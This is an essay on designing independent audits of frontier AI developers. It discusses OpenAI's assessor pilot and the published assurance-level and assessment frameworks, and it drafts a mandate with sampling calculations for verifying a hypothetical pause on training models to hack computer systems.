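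The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October all said this fell short of what Sam Altman had promised. Tomek Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. According to thezvi, Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman had publicly committed the company, and none of them had a good answer.

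They are right about the pledge. An employee can read internal messages and ask someone on another team what went wrong, while no assessor at OpenAI has access to its Slack. But OpenAI did not have to let anyone in, and six people who can examine models partway through training may find things that no outsider could have found a year earlier. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to follow this pilot with a longer assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

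Korbak's distinction between an auditor with general access and one hired for a specific job matters most for what the reports will leave out. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If all four find no problems, OpenAI could truthfully say that independent assessors found nothing wrong, and many people would assume this includes its safety practices.

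### When silence reads as clearance

Suppose a developer has completed ten training runs, and there is an even chance that one of them contains a serious incident. An evaluator who would certainly recognise it asks for all ten runs, receives six and finds nothing. If the developer chose the six at random, the chance that there was an incident is now 2 in 7, or about 29%. If the developer knew which run, if any, contained the incident and would always withhold it, the chance is still 50%. A reader who hears only that the evaluator found nothing will think the chance is close to zero.

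The reader can't work this out without knowing about the four missing runs. A report therefore has to state its scope, the requests that the company refused, and the effect of any redactions. ISED's guidance recommends that evaluators report their methods, conflicts of interest and statistical uncertainty. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score between 74% and 89% on similar ones. That range accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for a developer's refusal to allow some of them. The guidance doesn't cover refused requests or redactions that a company demands.

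Monitoring missions have reported what they could not see for years. The OSCE monitors in Ukraine would not say who had fired a mortar, but their daily reports listed the roads and villages that armed men had stopped them from reaching. Readers could see that a day with no recorded explosions in a closed area might mean only that no monitors had been there to count them.

Sometimes an evaluator can describe what it redacted and say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. When a reader asked about the missing parts of METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato replied that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this had changed the conclusions. Readers still had to take his word for it, but they knew what kind of material was missing and could ask informed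 questions about it.

A company may object that a list of refusals makes it look guilty even when it had good reasons to refuse. The evaluator can address this by printing the company's reason next to each refusal. If the company worries that the list will reveal a secret, such as the existence of an unannounced model, the evaluator can describe the material in general terms, for example as "records of one further training run". The evaluator should also leave out requests that had no real bearing on its question. Otherwise, it could make any company look secretive by asking for everything.

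A company could avoid a list of refusals by negotiating difficult subjects out of the scope before work starts, so that the evaluator never formally requests them. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey than the company agreed to. Without that footnote, a reader of METR's eventual report might have assumed that METR chose to study a single training run. An evaluator should therefore be free to publish the requests it made during negotiations as well as those it made afterwards.

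Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and described it as essential to the pilot. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale thought the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. If that happens, Apollo can explain that OpenAI's limits were the reason, which will make it harder for OpenAI to present the result as evidence that nothing was wrong.

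## Drafting a functional mandate for an AI auditor

A drafter can settle many limits like those of Apollo's pilot before the work starts, but two published designs disagree about how. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a developer as a whole. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers assessments fitted to particular questions.

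An invented example helps to compare them. A developer announces that from 1 January to 30 June it will not train its models to break into computer systems. Its rivals have made the same promise, and each says it will resume if another cheats. Some of the developer's staff think the pause is a mistake, and others suspect their colleagues of ignoring it. A regulator can fine the company for lying to the public but employs few people who can read a training record. An auditor has to find out whether the developer is keeping its promise.

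### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four areas of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. In each area the auditor would look at the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

Their main reason is what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers assume the finding applies to the whole. A developer may have many versions of a model and show the auditor the best-behaved one. It may change a model's filters or tools after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company with a well-guarded public product may also leave its model files exposed to thieves. In the invented case, an auditor who examined only the flagship model would miss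 hacking exercises in a smaller research model.

Few audits can go that deep, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how confident the auditor is in its findings, so an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The last column of the table applies each level to the pause.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | What it could say about the pause |
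|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | We saw no sign of banned training in the records we received for this model |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Samples of training logs, computing records, past decisions, staff from several departments | Undisclosed runs and long-running concealment | The runs we sampled kept to the pause |
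| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | No run above an agreed size broke the pause |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice visits, tests of the hardware, several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | The developer kept the pause, even allowing for attempts to deceive us |

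Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they judged that the two higher levels were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

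The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Anthropic expects to spend far more on its partnership with Accenture, so the harder problem is finding qualified people and building the tools. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if developers adopted the plan. That is a reason to look closely at how much auditing each promise needs, though it doesn't weaken the argument about abstraction errors.

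### Fitting the assessment to the question

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes methods that its member companies use or are considering. It leaves out broader auditing and checks of legal compliance, so it is only partly a rival to the plan for whole-company audits. It lists three functions for an outsider:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its whole argument for safety.
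- Robustness means testing the same claims with the outsider's own methods, including attacks on the safeguards.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise it lacks. A biologist might design a test for the company's internal use, for example.

The Forum gives practical reasons for fitting the work to the question. Few organisations can do these assessments well, repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing, and some of the material is too sensitive to share. The Forum therefore says developers should match the depth of an assessment to the danger. A targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary".

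For the pause, a developer following this approach would probably ask the assessor to confirm that none of its training runs was banned. It would list the runs and explain each one, and the assessor would check whether the evidence supported the claim. This would be quick and expose few secrets, but an assessor needs more information to find what a developer has left out than to check what it has included. The Frontier Model Forum itself notes that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which limits what reviewers learn about how it performs in practice.

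The approach does give the assessor a clear question. An AAL-3 auditor, free to examine anything in four areas of risk, could do useful work for years without telling the rivals whether the developer had kept the pause, which they need to know by the summer.

### What a public body should do itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, most of them American, in fields including aircraft, medical software, radio equipment and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or poorly understood, claims were costly to verify, information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market. They were heavily involved in aviation safety and in cybersecurity for nuclear power. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio equipment and company accounts, where there was much more to check and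 a failure would do less harm.

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are high or uncertain, or the information is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that best meets both needs.

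For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. A public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of audit staff.

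Stein and colleagues describe how these industries divide the work but did not measure which division works best. Their staffing estimate is rough and assumes an American AI industry worth $25 billion. Their reasoning still fits the pause well. Training records are sensitive, and rivals would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by the developer. A regulator without enough specialists can at least choose the auditor, so in the draft below the regulator appoints the auditor and a pooled industry fund pays.

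### Few functions and wide access

A third possible design, inferred from the monitoring missions, gives the auditor few powers to act but broad access to information. When missions became parties to a dispute, it was mostly because of their own actions. Narrow inspections failed because there were places the inspectors could not look. A drafter can restrict an auditor's actions without restricting its access, as the IAEA's Additional Protocol did.

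This design faces two good objections. UNSCOM also had wide access, and American intelligence exploited it, so a mandate has to control where information goes as well as who sees it. Developers may also care more about their secrets than about an auditor's advice, in which case the design would require them to share what they least want to share. In exchange for access, the auditor gives up any say over releases and any part in running the company.

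Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest. Anthropic says it wants to reduce the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's conditions for good evaluation, which include access to information about how models were trained and how their safeguards work. But METR can assess the company's risks, incidents and practices generally, which is a much larger job than checking one promise.

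A mandate for the pause could have eight clauses:

1. Object. The auditor will find out whether the developer carried out banned training between 1 January and 30 June. Banned training is any training that rewards a model for breaking into a computer system, whatever the developer calls it and whoever does it on the developer's behalf.
2. Functions. The auditor may inspect records, test models, interview people and report one of three verdicts: the developer kept the pause, the developer broke it, or the evidence does not settle the question. The auditor may not design repairs, advise on releases or pass one company's information to another.
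3. Access. The developer will list every training run and account for all its computing power. The auditor may choose any run and read its code, data, logs and related internal messages. The developer may withhold customer data and legal advice. If it refuses anything else, an arbitrator whom both chose in advance will decide within five working days. The auditor may count an unjustified refusal against the developer.
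4. Staff contacts. Anyone who works for the developer may talk privately to the auditor about the object without asking permission. The developer will tell its staff this in writing and will not punish them for doing so.
5. Reporting. The auditor will send its full report to the developer's board and the regulator on the same day, and publish a version 30 days later. The developer may correct facts and remove trade secrets and security details. It may not remove the verdict, the number of runs examined or the list of refusals.
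6. Widening. The auditor may follow evidence about the object into any record, whatever its date. To examine a different question it must ask the regulator, which will hear the developer and decide within ten working days. If the regulator misses the deadline, the auditor may go ahead. The auditor will publish each request and its outcome.
7. Emergencies. If the auditor sees a danger of serious harm within days, it will immediately tell the developer's head of security and the regulator what it has seen. They will decide what to do.
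8. Ending. The mandate ends when the auditor publishes its final report, by 30 September at the latest. The developer or the regulator may end it sooner with 30 days' public notice and written reasons. Access continues during the notice, and the auditor will then publish what it has found and what it has not yet examined.

### Borderline cases, widening and notice

The definition of banned training will cause the most arguments. Many companies train models to find flaws in their own software so that engineers can fix them. If a model proves that a flaw exists by exploiting it on a test copy, has it broken into a computer system? The developer and the regulator should answer such questions in an annex before January. If an unforeseen case arises later, the auditor should describe the training run and explain how the verdict depends on the way the definition is read. It should not choose a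 reading itself, because its job is only to check whether the developer kept its promise.

The widening clause distinguishes new evidence from new questions. Suppose an engineer renamed a set of hacking exercises "debugging" in December. The auditor may read the message about it even though it predates the pause, because the dates in the object determine which training counts as a violation, not which records the auditor can see. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, the agreed dates limited the inquiry itself.

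A new question needs a fresh decision, because an auditor who can choose its own questions may slowly become a general inspector whom nobody agreed to admit. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more freedom to adjust their scope, since important problems may appear only once the work is under way. They are right that this can happen, and the deadline is meant to keep the regulator's backlog from protecting the developer. A regulator could also abuse the clause by having the auditor investigate unrelated complaints for free. Publishing each request would make such abuse easier to notice, but the developer should also be able to challenge an unreasonable extension before the arbitrator.

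The rule that refusals may count against the developer comes from financial auditing, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI. The rule needs the arbitrator because a company may have a good reason to refuse, and a hurried auditor may miss it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for the most lenient auditor. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each of its four assessors.

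OpenAI's published protocols have six headings, covering scope, the on-site environment, disputes, staff discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. None mentions ending an assessment early. The draft lets the developer withdraw, as Egypt could in 1967, but the notice period gives the auditor a month to finish its current checks and the rivals time to ask why.

### What access buys

To check the pause, the auditor needs the records of the training runs. Testing the finished model would be a poor way to check, because a model may be good at hacking without any banned training. Suppose the developer lists 5,000 runs, most of them small experiments, and 100 of the 5,000 (2%) broke the pause.

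A run drawn at random has a 98% chance of being innocent. The chance that 100 such runs are all innocent is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of drawing at least one violation is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

With 150 runs it is about 95%. (Drawing from a list of 5,000 without repeats makes both figures very slightly higher.)

This assumes that the auditor recognises a violation when it reads the record. If the developer disguises its violations so well that the auditor spots only one in four, each draw has a 0.5% chance of exposing one.

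| Runs drawn at random | Chance of finding a violation if all are recognisable | Chance if the auditor recognises one in four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | 53% |
| 600 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The auditor can overcome this disguise by reading four times as many records or by learning to read them better. If internal messages and interviews helped it to recognise half the violations instead of a quarter, 150 runs would give it a 78% chance, the same as if it had doubled the sample. If it could never recognise the disguised runs, a larger sample would not help at all.

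The calculation also fails if the developer picks the sample. The developer can supply 150 of its 4,900 innocent runs, which reduces the auditor's chance of finding a violation to zero. Leaving the banned runs off the list has the same effect. Computing records are a partial check against omitted runs. If the developer's chips worked for a million hours and the listed runs account for only 900,000, the auditor should ask about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting, and warn that it is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing on trust.

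A random sample can miss a violation even when the developer's list of runs is honest. If the developer broke the pause in just one enormous run, a sample of 150 runs from 5,000 would have a 3% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore examine every large run and sample only the small ones. If it finds nothing, it can report that it would probably have caught violations occurring in about 2% of runs, but not that there were none.

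False alarms matter too. An auditor who flags 1% of innocent runs has a 78% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 150, even if the developer has kept its promise. Because rivals are waiting for an excuse to resume, a second examiner should check any flagged run, and the developer should have a chance to explain it, before the auditor announces a verdict.

### Four events that test the draft

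In February the auditor notices that hundreds of contractors can access a server holding an unreleased model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. This access has nothing to do with the pause. Nobody seems about to steal the weights, so the emergencies clause does not clearly apply. The auditor could ask for a wider mandate, but it would have to publish the request, which might alert a thief.

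The draft therefore needs another sentence: "The auditor will report any serious danger it comes across outside the object to the board and the regulator in confidence, and will not investigate it further without permission." This widens the mandate slightly, and the developer may object, but the auditor only passes on what it has already seen. Few good auditors would accept a duty to stay silent about an open server. The broader mandate that Brundage and colleagues propose would not need the extra sentence, because information security is one of its four areas.

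In March an engineer gives the auditor 40 pages of internal messages which suggest that a team relabelled hacking exercises as debugging. The staff clause protects her for talking but doesn't cover copying company files. Some of the pages contain a customer's data and a release date. The auditor should set those pages aside unread, as far as possible, and use its own access to request all messages about debugging exercises from that period. If the official copies match, it can rely on them without revealing that it had a source. Checking against the official copies also guards against forgery, which is a real possibility when rivals want the developer to fail the audit.

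Wide access makes leaks less necessary, because an engineer only has to tell the auditor where to look. The staff clause should say that employees may point to a record or show it on a company screen, but may not take copies out of the company. At OpenAI, no assessor can read the company's Slack messages, so an assessor who received such copies would find them much harder to check.

By April the auditor has confirmed one violation. A team launched a banned run under a false label, which the developer's software accepted without checking. The developer asks the auditor to help build a filter that would block such runs. The functions clause forbids this because the auditor would then spend May and June judging its own filter. The work is otherwise a respectable job for an outsider, and the Frontier Model Forum would call it supplementation. The auditor can instead explain how the false label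 got through and let another firm design the repair. This may take longer, and the other firm may be less capable because the field has so few experts. The delay is tolerable because the auditor can check the runs by hand in the meantime.

In May a state prosecutor who is suing the developer demands the auditor's whole file. A real auditor could easily face this, because California is suing OpenAI. The draft gives the regulator the full report but has no terms covering the interview notes or requests from anyone else. The auditor can limit what it would have to hand over by deciding in January what to keep and for how long, since destroying notes after a demand arrives may be a crime.

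The reporting clause should therefore limit disclosure to what the law requires, and have the auditor notify the developer of any disclosure where possible and store interview notes without names. The auditor must also tell employees before each interview that a court may later read what they say, even though some will then say less.

### Two rival states

The draft needs much larger changes if two rival states promise each other the same pause and send inspectors to check it. No regulator has authority over both states, and each may see the other's AI as a military threat. The functions clause can stay almost the same, though, because inspectors would still report whether each state had kept the pause and leave the response to governments.

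Every clause that mentions the regulator has to change. A joint commission with equal numbers from each side could appoint the inspectors, under a rule like UNMOVIC's that they take no instructions from any government. The object must also cover state and military laboratories, or each side could move the banned work there. Neither state is likely to let the other's nominees read its training code, so inspectors may have to check something cruder than the purpose of a run, such as how much computing power it used. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would also cover some harmless training and miss small hacking runs.

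Access is the hardest clause to rewrite. An inspector has to allow for a government that forges records, orders staff to lie and hides an entire data centre. Random sampling would miss any runs in an undeclared building. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for this situation. They describe it as "treaty-grade" and suggest it might one day verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards. It would include short-notice visits, records that reveal tampering, and destroying sample chips to look for hidden changes. Two states that signed an agreement before these methods were ready would have to accept weaker assurance.

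Wide access is also more dangerous here than at a company, because an inspector who learns where a data centre gets its power also learns where to bomb it. The states might therefore prefer sealed instruments that report only whether a run exceeded the limit. This weakens the case for the third design, which assumes that the people being examined can safely let an outsider see nearly everything.

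The staff clause would be almost worthless, because an engineer who talks privately to foreign inspectors could be charged with spying, and a promise from her employer would not protect her. Each state would have to change its own law, and inspectors would have reason to doubt that a state would apply the new law to someone who had exposed a violation. Inspectors would therefore have to rely more on hardware and records.

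Publication matters less if both states receive the same findings on the same day, because the state that a violation would harm can then respond, as in Sinai. Some emergency reports should go to the host first. If inspectors find poorly guarded model weights in one state, telling the other at once would give it a chance to steal them, so the host should have a fixed time to secure them before the other state hears. Both states should hear immediately about a danger that has already crossed the border.

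The two states could not use the draft's rule for widening the mandate either, because if both had to agree to each new inspection, the one under suspicion would refuse. They could instead give each side a fixed number of challenge inspections, perhaps four a year, which it could demand at short notice without giving reasons. The limit would discourage harassment, and the inspectors would report any refusal to both sides.

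Thirty days' notice would also be too short. If a banned training run takes three months to produce a useful model, a state that started training when its 30 days' notice expired would leave its rival four months to respond. Six months' notice would give the rival nine months, as long as the departing state waited for the notice to expire before it started. Inspectors should therefore keep full access until the last day of the notice period.
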